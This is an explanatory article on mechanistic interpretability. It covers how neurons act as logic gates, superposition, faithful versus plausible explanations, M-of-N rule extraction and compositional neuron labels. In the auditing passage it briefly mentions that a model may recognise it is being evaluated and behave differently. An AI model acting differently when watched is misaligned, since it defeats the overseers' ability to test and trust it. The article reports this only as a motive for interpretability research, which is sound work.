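# Explaining a Trained Neural Network in Plain Words and Logical Operations

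## What does it mean to explain a trained model in words?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple computing units, called neurons, which a computer adjusts by training on examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, write text and program code. An explanation in words states in ordinary language what a network, or some part of it, does and how. For example, "this neuron detects dogs" describes a single neuron, while "the model answers 'park' when it detects both a dog and grass" covers more of the computation. Researchers often build these statements from the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which are brief and have exact meanings. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained network as well as its outputs.

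### Why the weights are not an explanation

The neurons of a network stand in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer before it passes on, multiplies every one of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the neuron's activation. (The same word is used for the list of numbers that a whole layer outputs.) A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1, so the activation is 1. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −0.5 and the activation is 0. The earlier neuron therefore excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits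 it if the weight is negative.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It alternates layers of neurons with layers of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. The model uses the final total to compute a score for each possible next token.

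Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The finished network therefore doesn't come with a description of how it works.

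Researchers can read every weight in a trained network exactly, repeat any run and change any value, and still not understand the system. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this problem at length. Similarly, a physicist who could see and move every atom in the atmosphere would still not understand the weather. Only a reader who knows what two neurons respond to can begin to interpret a weight of 0.37 between them as meaning that the presence of one thing counts moderately in favour of another.

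### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and they add that changing this activation moves the output towards or away from things to do with blue. Often no single neuron matches the property. The feature may then be a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another might track dogs although neither does so alone. Barez and colleagues consider treating features as directions a useful approximation that fails in some cases. They also note that a network may represent properties for which people have no word, so some features may not have a short label.

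A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In* (2020), which set out much of this vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no hidden property that the three share. Such neurons make a network harder to explain in words, especially when they connect to each other. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

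The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a dedicated car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

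A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. The car detector just mentioned is part of a circuit in which it receives positive input from wheel detectors in the lower part of its field of view and from window detectors in the upper part.

An intervention is a change to an activation inside the model, made to see how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher records an activation during the Italian prompt and inserts it at the same place during the French one. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

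An ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or replacing it with an uninformative value such as its average. For example, researchers might ablate the wheel detectors and see whether the car detector still responds. They rely on such tests because an activation can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. The result holds only for the kind of inputs they used, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, includes this restriction in its description of the method.

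### AND, OR and NOT

A gate is an operation that takes true-or-false statements and returns true or false. A Boolean formula combines such statements with gates, as in "wheels AND windows AND NOT dog". Three gates are enough, and a truth table defines each one by listing its output for every combination of inputs.

| A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
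| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

OR is inclusive here, so it is also true when both inputs are true. The "either but not both" of everyday speech is a different gate, XOR, which is equivalent to "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)".

De Morgan's laws state how NOT passes through the other two gates:

- NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B).
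- NOT (A OR B) is the same as (NOT A) AND (NOT B).

Suppose a neuron is active on every picture except those that show both wheels and windows. One researcher might describe it as "NOT (wheels AND windows)" and another as "wheels are missing OR windows are missing". These formulas describe the same function, because both are false when a picture shows wheels and windows and true otherwise. The choice between AND and OR in an explanation therefore depends partly on whether its author counts the presence of a thing or its absence as "true".

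Activations can take many values, so describing a network as logic gates also requires a cut-off above which an activation counts as true. Whether a neuron then behaves like an AND or an OR depends on its weights and bias.

### Four things an explanation may describe

A sentence about a network can describe when a part is active, what effect the part has, how several parts combine into a computation, or why the model gave a particular output. People switch between these without noticing, and a correct description of when a part is active can be wrong as a description of its effect.

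Imagine a model that writes one-word captions for photographs. One of its neurons has an activation of 1 on every photograph of a dog and 0 on all others. The neuron's outgoing weight is 0 to the score for "dog" and +2 to the score for "park", and other neurons supply the answer "dog". Ablating this neuron doesn't change how the model names dogs, but makes it answer "park" less often. "Fires on dogs" describes exactly when the neuron is active, but most readers will wrongly take it to mean that the neuron makes the model answer "dog".

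Real features can have the same split. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war in the output. Both facts are needed to see that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Sharkey and colleagues likewise prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a component and what its activation causes.

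Even a correct list of causes and effects doesn't show how the parts combine. For example, the caption model might have a second neuron that fires on grass and, like the dog neuron, adds 2 to the score for "park". If the model answers "park" whenever that score exceeds 3, it needs a dog AND grass. If the threshold is 1, a dog OR grass is enough. The neurons' labels and outgoing weights are the same in both cases. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) makes the related point that researchers who divide a network into the wrong parts can describe every part perfectly and still not explain the whole.

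An explanation of a single output is narrower still. "The model answered 'park' because of the dog" may be true of one photograph and irrelevant to the next, where the model gave that answer because of grass. With the lower bar, the explanation is awkward even for one photograph that shows both a dog and grass, because the answer would have been the same without the dog. Research on circuits has divided in the same way. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that reproduce a capability across a whole set of inputs from circuits that trace the model's decision on one input.

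### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it is true of the computation the model performs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction in nearly these terms and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a full list of the multiplications behind an output is faithful, but hardly anyone would find it illuminating. "The model called this animal a wolf because of its muzzle" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the snow in the background.

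Fluent writing makes an explanation more plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would say about the decision, and need not include any step that compares those sentences with what happened inside the model. Such a generator can produce the same fluent sentence about the muzzle whether the model used the muzzle or the snow, so the fluency does not help a reader tell which one the model used.

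This has become a practical problem because language models produce coherent reasons for almost anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that users may over-rely on a model's step-by-step explanations even when these are incorrect, and *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that apparent rationality can raise trust without justifying it. People also give explanations for several purposes, including persuasion. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) therefore treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer that may conflict with the listener's interests. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the reason reflects how the program reached the forecast. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

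Faithfulness comes in degrees, and researchers use the word for more than one standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. For example, a network might compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The explanation "It adds them one after another" would predict the right answer for every n but describe the wrong steps, so it would be faithful only behaviourally. Formal tests of the intermediate steps generally use interventions, in which researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

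### What people want the explanations for

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds another quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. Users with different goals need different kinds of explanation.

An account of a single error is often enough to start debugging. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. More test photographs of the same sort would not expose this fault, because they also contain fingers. An engineer with a faithful statement of what the model relies on knows which photographs to add to the training set.

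An explanation used for auditing has to cover more of the model. Auditors look for rare and serious failures, which a finite list of test questions may never trigger. A model may also recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently, which is one of the main reasons Barez and colleagues give for looking inside it. But auditors would most like to establish a negative, such as "nothing in this model leads it to insert flaws into code", and that claim applies to every part of the network, including the parts nobody has described yet.

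Predicting a model's behavior means saying what it will do on inputs that no one has tried. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers find it difficult to foresee how general-purpose models will behave and why. An explanation's fit to past outputs is a weak guide to how well it will predict new ones. For example, "it answers 'park' when there is a dog" and "it answers 'park' when there is a dog AND grass" both fit every photograph of a dog on a lawn, but they predict different answers for a dog on a beach. To know in advance which explanation to believe, an engineer needs an account of how the model combines its neurons.

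## When does a neuron work as an AND, OR or NOT gate?

A gate is an exact description of a neuron when the neuron's inputs and output can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The simplest neuron of this kind is the threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. Most neurons in today's networks take in and pass on a range of values, so a gate only summarizes their behavior and can be inaccurate.

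### Threshold neurons

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, worked out how nerve cells relate to logic. They assumed that a cell either fires or doesn't, that it fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active together, and that a single active inhibitory input stops it. The formula for when a cell fires then lists every set of excitatory inputs large enough to reach the threshold, with AND between the inputs in a set and OR between the sets, and adds the condition that no inhibitory input is active. For example, a cell that needs two of the inputs a, b and c fires when (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c).

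They also did the reverse, building small nets for a OR b, a AND b, and a AND NOT b. A plain NOT is missing because a cell in their model can't fire when all its inputs are silent. An artificial neuron can, if its bias is positive. With a weight of −1 and a bias of 0.5, its sum is 0.5 when the input is 0 and −0.5 when the input is 1, so it computes NOT.

Two weights of 1 give AND with a bias of −1.5 and OR with a bias of −0.5:

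| a | b | a + b − 1.5 | output (AND) | a + b − 0.5 | output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The AND and OR gates have the same weights and differ only in their bias. Any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives AND, and any bias above −1 and up to 0 gives OR.

### XOR needs two layers

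No single threshold neuron computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Call the weights v and w and the bias c. The neuron would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Both inputs 0, output 0: c ≤ 0
- Only a is 1, output 1: v + c > 0
- Only b is 1, output 1: w + c > 0
- Both inputs 1, output 0: v + w + c ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives v + w + 2c > 0, so v + w + c > −c. Since c is at most 0, v + w + c must be positive, which contradicts the last condition. If a neuron is off when both inputs are off, and either input alone activates it, then both together must activate it too. Of the 16 possible truth tables for two inputs, a single threshold neuron can produce all except XOR and its negation.

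A second layer solves the problem by computing (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The first layer contains the OR neuron and the AND neuron from the table above. The output neuron has a weight of 1 on the OR neuron, a weight of −1 on the AND neuron, and a bias of −0.5.

| a | b | OR neuron | AND neuron | sum at the output neuron | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
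| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Another network could compute XOR as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), with different neurons in its first layer. "It computes XOR" therefore correctly describes both networks' outputs, but you can't tell from it which gates are inside. Several logical readings may also fit the same trained network.

### Inputs that are not 0 or 1

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) as an AND gate. This is exact when a and b are each 0 or 1, because a + b − 1 equals 1 if both inputs are 1 and is otherwise zero or negative, which ReLU turns into 0.

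The same neuron also outputs 1 when a = 2 and b = 0. Suppose a measures how strongly the network detects a dog and b how strongly it detects grass. A photograph of a pack of dogs on a beach might give these values, and the "dog AND grass" neuron would respond just as it does to one dog on a lawn.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | are both present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
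| 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | yes, weakly |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | yes |

No choice of weights fixes this. If a neuron activates for a and b together but not for either alone, both weights must be positive, because adding either input to the other has to raise the sum. But if the weight on a is positive, a large enough a activates the neuron on its own.

The AND reading is safer when the inputs can't exceed 1, because a + b can then be greater than 1 only if both are above 0. Older networks often used the logistic function, which keeps every activation between 0 and 1. ReLU has no upper limit, so a researcher needs to know how large a ReLU neuron's inputs get before labeling it "AND". The description "It adds a and b and passes on whatever exceeds 1" is correct for inputs of any size and hardly longer.

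### Neurons that count votes

Describing a neuron with gates can also fail when every value is 0 or 1, because the formula can be too long to read. For example, a threshold neuron with 21 inputs, a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −10.5 takes a majority vote, outputting 1 when at least 11 inputs are 1.

A neuron that takes a majority vote of 21 inputs is described exactly by "at least 11 of the 21". The 1943 method instead lists every set of inputs that makes the neuron fire, which gives 1,048,576 sets. Most are redundant, because any set of more than 11 inputs contains a smaller set that is also enough. Removing these leaves 352,716 sets of exactly 11, and no formula that joins AND-terms with OR can use fewer terms. Written out in full, that formula would name an input 3,879,876 times.

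A formula with intermediate results could be much shorter. For example, it could add up the inputs in binary and compare the total with 11. But the reader would have to recognise that the gates form an adder, and would then probably still describe the rule as "at least 11 of the 21".

An AND of 21 inputs requires all 21 to be on, an OR requires at least one, and the neurons between these two extremes require at least some number from 2 to 20. This short description works only because all the weights are equal, and training seldom produces equal weights.

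Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, dealt with unequal weights by rounding them into groups. They built a network out of rules that experts had written, trained it on examples, and then turned it back into rules. Earlier methods searched each neuron for every set of inputs that could activate it, much like the recipe above. Towell and Shavlik noticed that the resulting lists of rules often amounted to requiring that a certain number of conditions be true. In one of their examples, four rules are equivalent to "if 3 of {B, C, D, not(E)} then A".

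Their method looks for such M-of-N rules directly. It groups connections of similar weight and gives each one the group's average weight. Then it deletes groups that make no difference, retrains the biases, and turns what is left into rules. In one example, a neuron had four connections with a weight of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. The four weak connections could never change whether the neuron became active, so the rule was "2 of 3", counting only the strong connections.

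They tested this on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. A promoter network with about 3,000 connections was reduced to nine rules, one of which requires 3 of 5 particular nucleotides at set positions. The older approach produced 322 rules on average for the same problem.

The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% of those for recognising where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. When the network was wrong, however, the rules gave the same answer only 10% and 31% of the time. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to debug a network, because the rules don't reproduce most of its mistakes. The 10% and 31% figures probably rest on few cases, though, since networks make few mistakes on their own training examples.

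A further test used invented problems with a known correct rule. In all but one variant, the extracted rules needed less training data than the network to get every case right. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction deletes weak connections that had been causing mistakes. This is useful for someone who wants rules about DNA, but it also means that the rules and the network are different functions.

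The method assumes that every neuron's activation is close to 0 or 1, which a steep logistic function can more or less guarantee but ReLU cannot. It also assumes that neurons keep their meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik could label hidden neurons because they had built them from named rules, whereas an ordinary network's neurons start from random weights and have no names.

### Many gates in one layer

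Each gate so far has used its own neuron. At that rate, computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough if only a few features are present at a time.

In this construction, each neuron connects to a random selection of features with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1. Its activation is the number of its features that are present, minus one (or 0 if none is). To find "dog AND grass", a later part of the network averages all the neurons connected to both dog and grass. Suppose there are three such neurons, and the first is also connected to car, the second to snow and the third to hat.

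| the photograph shows | activations | average | correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, grass | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, car | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| dog, grass, car | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| dog, car, snow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first neuron also helps to compute "dog AND car" and "grass AND car", so the network uses superposition in computation as well as in storage. This causes an error whenever other features are present. With a cut-off of 0.5, the last photograph counts as containing grass.

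Averaging over more neurons reduces the error. For m features and d neurons, Hänni and colleagues show that the error is at most on the order of log⁴m/√d when the number of features present stays fixed. Keeping the error below a chosen ε therefore requires on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons, which for large m is far fewer than the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features. If the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer, the number of neurons required rises to roughly √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

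These results describe what happens as m grows without limit, and they're a poor guide to real sizes. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula taken at face value gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the roughly 500 billion needed to give each pair of features its own neuron. The proof shows only that sharing neurons works in principle.

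Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to find a limit on this sharing. Suppose a network must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, given the right weights. Each list needs different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to tell all the lists apart, which is on the order of m′ log m′. A layer of n neurons that reads from another layer of n has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′), which for a million ANDs is about 4,500 neurons, up to a constant factor.

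Their own construction comes close to this limit and makes no errors, provided that few features are present. The limit is consistent with the smaller numbers of Hänni and colleagues, because their network always computes the same list, all the pairs, and so doesn't have to record which list was chosen. A number of neurons proportional to log m′ can be enough to represent m′ features without computing anything, which is far fewer than either construction uses.

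### What the errors do to a logical description

In such a network, "this part computes dog AND grass" is true only when not too many other features are present. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated when this holds for features stored in random directions. They gave every pair of features its own threshold neuron, which adds the readings of the two features. Without interference from other features, the total would be 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off of 1.5, the neuron gives a wrong answer if interference raises a total of 1, or lowers a total of 2, by more than 0.5.

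For a million features with 20 present at a time, their formulas give a minimum width of about 4,700 dimensions for every pair to come out right, though the formulas are exact only in the limit of very large networks. Raising the cut-off to about 1.6 reduces this width to about 3,200, because pairs with one feature present vastly outnumber pairs with both, which makes false alarms the greater danger. In a narrower layer, or on an input with many more than 20 features present, some gates will almost certainly fail. Such an input may be the kind of unusual case an auditor cares about.

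Errors can also grow from layer to layer, since each layer of gates takes the noisy outputs of the previous one as its inputs. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network can compute a long logical circuit correctly on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which few features are active at every step. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments with small disturbances as evidence that large language models also correct errors in particular features. If they do, a logical description of them might be more accurate than the raw interference suggests.

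It is less clear whether ordinary training leads to such shared gates. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their designs in small networks trained in the usual way. In another series of experiments, a toy network with only 50 neurons had to compute ReLU, rather than AND, for each of 100 inputs. The first version appeared to succeed, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage to a side effect of the design, which mixed other inputs into the target answers. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

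Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalises large misses more heavily. Their network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they placed the activations caused by one input on another input's neurons, the strongest output was the second input's in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the pattern of neurons identifies the input. However, the outputs were systematically too small, which limits how much an active input leaks into the others. Even this network only approximately computes ReLU of each input.

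Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights allows a suitable weighted sum to read off the AND of any two of its inputs. Finding that "dog AND grass" can be read from a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there, or that any later layer uses it. Shi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and ask for evidence about the model's later computation.

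### Networks built from gates

Real nerve cells change with use, but McCulloch and Pitts argued that a fictitious network with fixed connections could stand in for a changing one. They didn't consider this equivalence "a factual explanation", because the real changes depend on electrical and chemical processes. Similarly, a formula fitted to a trained neuron may match its outputs without describing how the neuron produces them. One way to avoid this problem is to build the network from logic gates.

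In a differentiable logic gate network, each node takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible two-input gates. Training works by small adjustments, and nobody can adjust a choice between AND and OR by a small amount. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual way round this. The designers replace every gate by a smooth function that agrees with it on 0 and 1, such as the product a × b for AND. During training, each node outputs a weighted mixture of all 16, as *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) sets out:

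output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

The functions f₁ to f₁₆ are the gates, and the shares p₁ to p₁₆ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the shares. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest share, so the finished network consists only of logic gates.

This last step can change what the network does. For example, if a node has a share of 0.6 for AND and 0.4 for OR, the mixture outputs 0.4 on inputs of 1 and 0, but the finished node, now a pure AND, outputs 0. The formula therefore describes the finished network exactly but only approximates the mixture that training produced.

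*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design, in which each node is an AND or an OR of any number of inputs. Each input has a weight between −1 and 1 that represents how likely it is to belong in the formula, and a negative weight means NOT. In an AND node, an input with value x and a positive weight w contributes the factor 1 − w(1 − x), and the node multiplies the factors. If w is 0, the factor is always 1 and the input has no effect, while if w is 1, the factor is x, so an absent input (x = 0) makes the whole product 0. Weights in between mean "probably required", which is harder to read as logic, so the method simplifies the network after training.

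One such network was trained on finished games of tic-tac-toe, labeled only by whether X had won. It recovered the rules exactly, as an OR over the eight possible lines, each an AND of three squares. An earlier design with similar nodes but an ordinary weighted sum at the end spread the same knowledge over many nodes and was much harder to read.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) reports that gate networks can match the accuracy of small conventional networks on tables of data while needing far less computation to run. It also reports that they are hard to train and stop improving early, which limits how deep they can be. The evidence so far comes mainly from tables and image classification, and it doesn't show that anyone could build a large language model this way.

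### Is a long exact formula an explanation?

A gate network that recognises handwritten digits with 50,000 gates would have a formula as faithful as a full list of a network's multiplications, and just as hard to understand. A reader wouldn't learn much from any one part of it either, such as "pixel 212 is dark AND NOT pixel 240 is dark". The tic-tac-toe formula is easy to read because it's short and its inputs have familiar names. Tables of medical or industrial data also have named columns, which is probably part of why researchers in this area favour them.

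The majority neuron can be described exactly either as "at least 11 of the 21" or by a formula with 352,716 terms, but only the short phrase lets a person who sees 9 active inputs say at once that two more would change the output. If an explanation must let a person predict and reason in this way, the formula isn't one, although it contains all the information. Someone still has to find the short phrase, and a neuron with 21 quite different weights may not have one. The choice is then between a list of weights and a simplified rule that is sometimes wrong, like those of Towell and Shavlik.

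A computer can still use a long formula. Programs called SAT solvers search for an input that makes a formula true. An engineer could use one to check whether a gate network can ever approve a loan when the applicant's income is below some limit. If the solver reports that no such input exists, it has proved this for every possible applicant, and the engineer can rely on the proof without understanding the gates. For large formulas, the search can take too long to be practical.

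## How are logical formulas found for the neurons of a trained network?

An ordinary network's hidden neurons have no names, so a formula over a neuron's direct inputs would read like "neuron 12 AND NOT neuron 88". Researchers therefore describe a neuron in terms of the picture or sentence that the network receives. They take images in which people have marked the water, beds and skyscrapers, record where the neuron is active, and have a computer search for the combination of labels that best matches those areas. The resulting formula summarises when the neuron is active but doesn't list the logic gates that would compute its activity.

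### One label for each neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the forerunner of this approach, gave each neuron a single label. Bau, Zhou and colleagues studied image classifiers in which a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture, and so produces a map of activations instead of one number. They compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

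They first turned each neuron's activations into a true-or-false mask. The cut-off was the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. Then they compared the mask with that of every concept by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (places where the neuron is active AND the concept is present) / (places where the neuron is active OR the concept is present)

The IoU is 1 if the two masks coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues counted the neuron as a detector of that concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

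A good score must penalize a concept both for being too broad and for being too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why with a neuron that is active only on pets and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" is true of every picture that activates the neuron, so a test that uses only those pictures scores it as high as "pet". Every dog activates the neuron, so a test that uses only pictures of dogs gives "dog" a perfect score. The IoU is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". The paper also checks whether 18 scoring measures detect when a correct concept is made too narrow by deleting labels or too broad by adding them. IoU was one of only five that passed both checks.

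Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are the right units to label. They replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them that carried the same information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual neurons therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures, at least in that layer.

Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the deepest layer they checked, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The raters saw only the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly, so they could not tell when a label was too general.

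### From one label to a formula

A single label can mislead, as when one neuron in a scene-classification network got the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, although it responds to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore extended the search to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. Joining labels this way is easy because a computer can combine their masks position by position.

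Suppose a neuron is active at 100 places:

| formula | places it covers | places shared with the neuron | union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 120 | 60 | 160 | 0.375 |
| water OR river | 160 | 85 | 175 | 0.486 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 80 | 130 | 0.615 |

Adding "river" brings in 40 more places, and the neuron is active at 25 of them. Adding "AND NOT blue" then removes 50 places. The neuron is active at only 5 of these, so the other 45 were false matches.

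The computer can't try every formula. With the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used, there are about 12 billion ways to chain up to three of them with OR, AND and AND NOT, though some are equivalent. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at a time. It scores every single concept by IoU and keeps the best ten. Then it extends each of the ten with every concept, using each of the three operators, and keeps the best ten of the roughly 33,000 new formulas. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

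The table's formula comes from a real neuron, but it fit that neuron much less closely than in the table. The IoU was 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river", and 0.16 after adding "AND NOT blue".

### Coherent and polysemantic neurons

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little.

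An IoU of 0.099 is still low, since two masks of 100 places each reach it if they share just 18. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, later found that in the same kind of network, a three-concept formula covered on average only 15% of the places where its neuron was strongly active.

Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 random neurons. They judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic, such as one with the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". The 88 meaningful neurons fell into three groups:

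- 50 had formulas whose words obviously belong together, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower".
- 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails.
- 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list things that have them. A person had to look at the pictures and supply the short phrase. Whether a neuron counts as meaningful or polysemantic therefore depends on whether a reader can think of a property that the listed things share.

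In the published reviews from NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked whether different neurons get similar formulas. Mu and Andreas replied that only 42% of the concepts found were unique to one neuron when each explanation had a single label, but 97% were unique with three concepts and 100% with ten. They took this as a sign that neurons specialise. Part of the rise is probably just due to the larger number of possible explanations, since 512 neurons are less likely to get the same one when there are billions of formulas than when there are 1,105 labels.

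### Are neurons with good formulas better neurons?

The scene classifier tended to do better when it relied on concepts that people recognise. The higher a neuron's IoU, the more accurate the classifier tended to be on images that activated the neuron, though the correlation was modest, at 0.31.

The opposite happened in language inference, where a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Mu and Andreas searched for formulas over the words and parts of speech in each sentence and the share of words the two have in common. The model was less accurate when the neurons with the best formulas were active, with a correlation of −0.60.

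The formulas suggest why. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained words like "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Such words often go with contradictions in the training data, but judging whether two sentences contradict each other requires comparing them. A neuron that a few words can describe well probably relies on this kind of shortcut.

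A reviewer pointed out that a link between interpretability and accuracy might not appear because the search hadn't generated the right explanations. The researchers agreed, since the available concepts define what counts as "interpretable" here. Another reviewer thought language inference was a poor choice because its datasets are badly built. The researchers replied that they had chosen it for this reason, to see how a model's known shortcuts appear in single neurons.

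### Using the formulas to fool the network

A correct formula should help a person predict how changing the input will change the output. Mu and Andreas tested this by editing inputs by hand. The layers they studied feed directly into the final scores, so they could use the weight from a neuron to an answer to see which answer the neuron supports.

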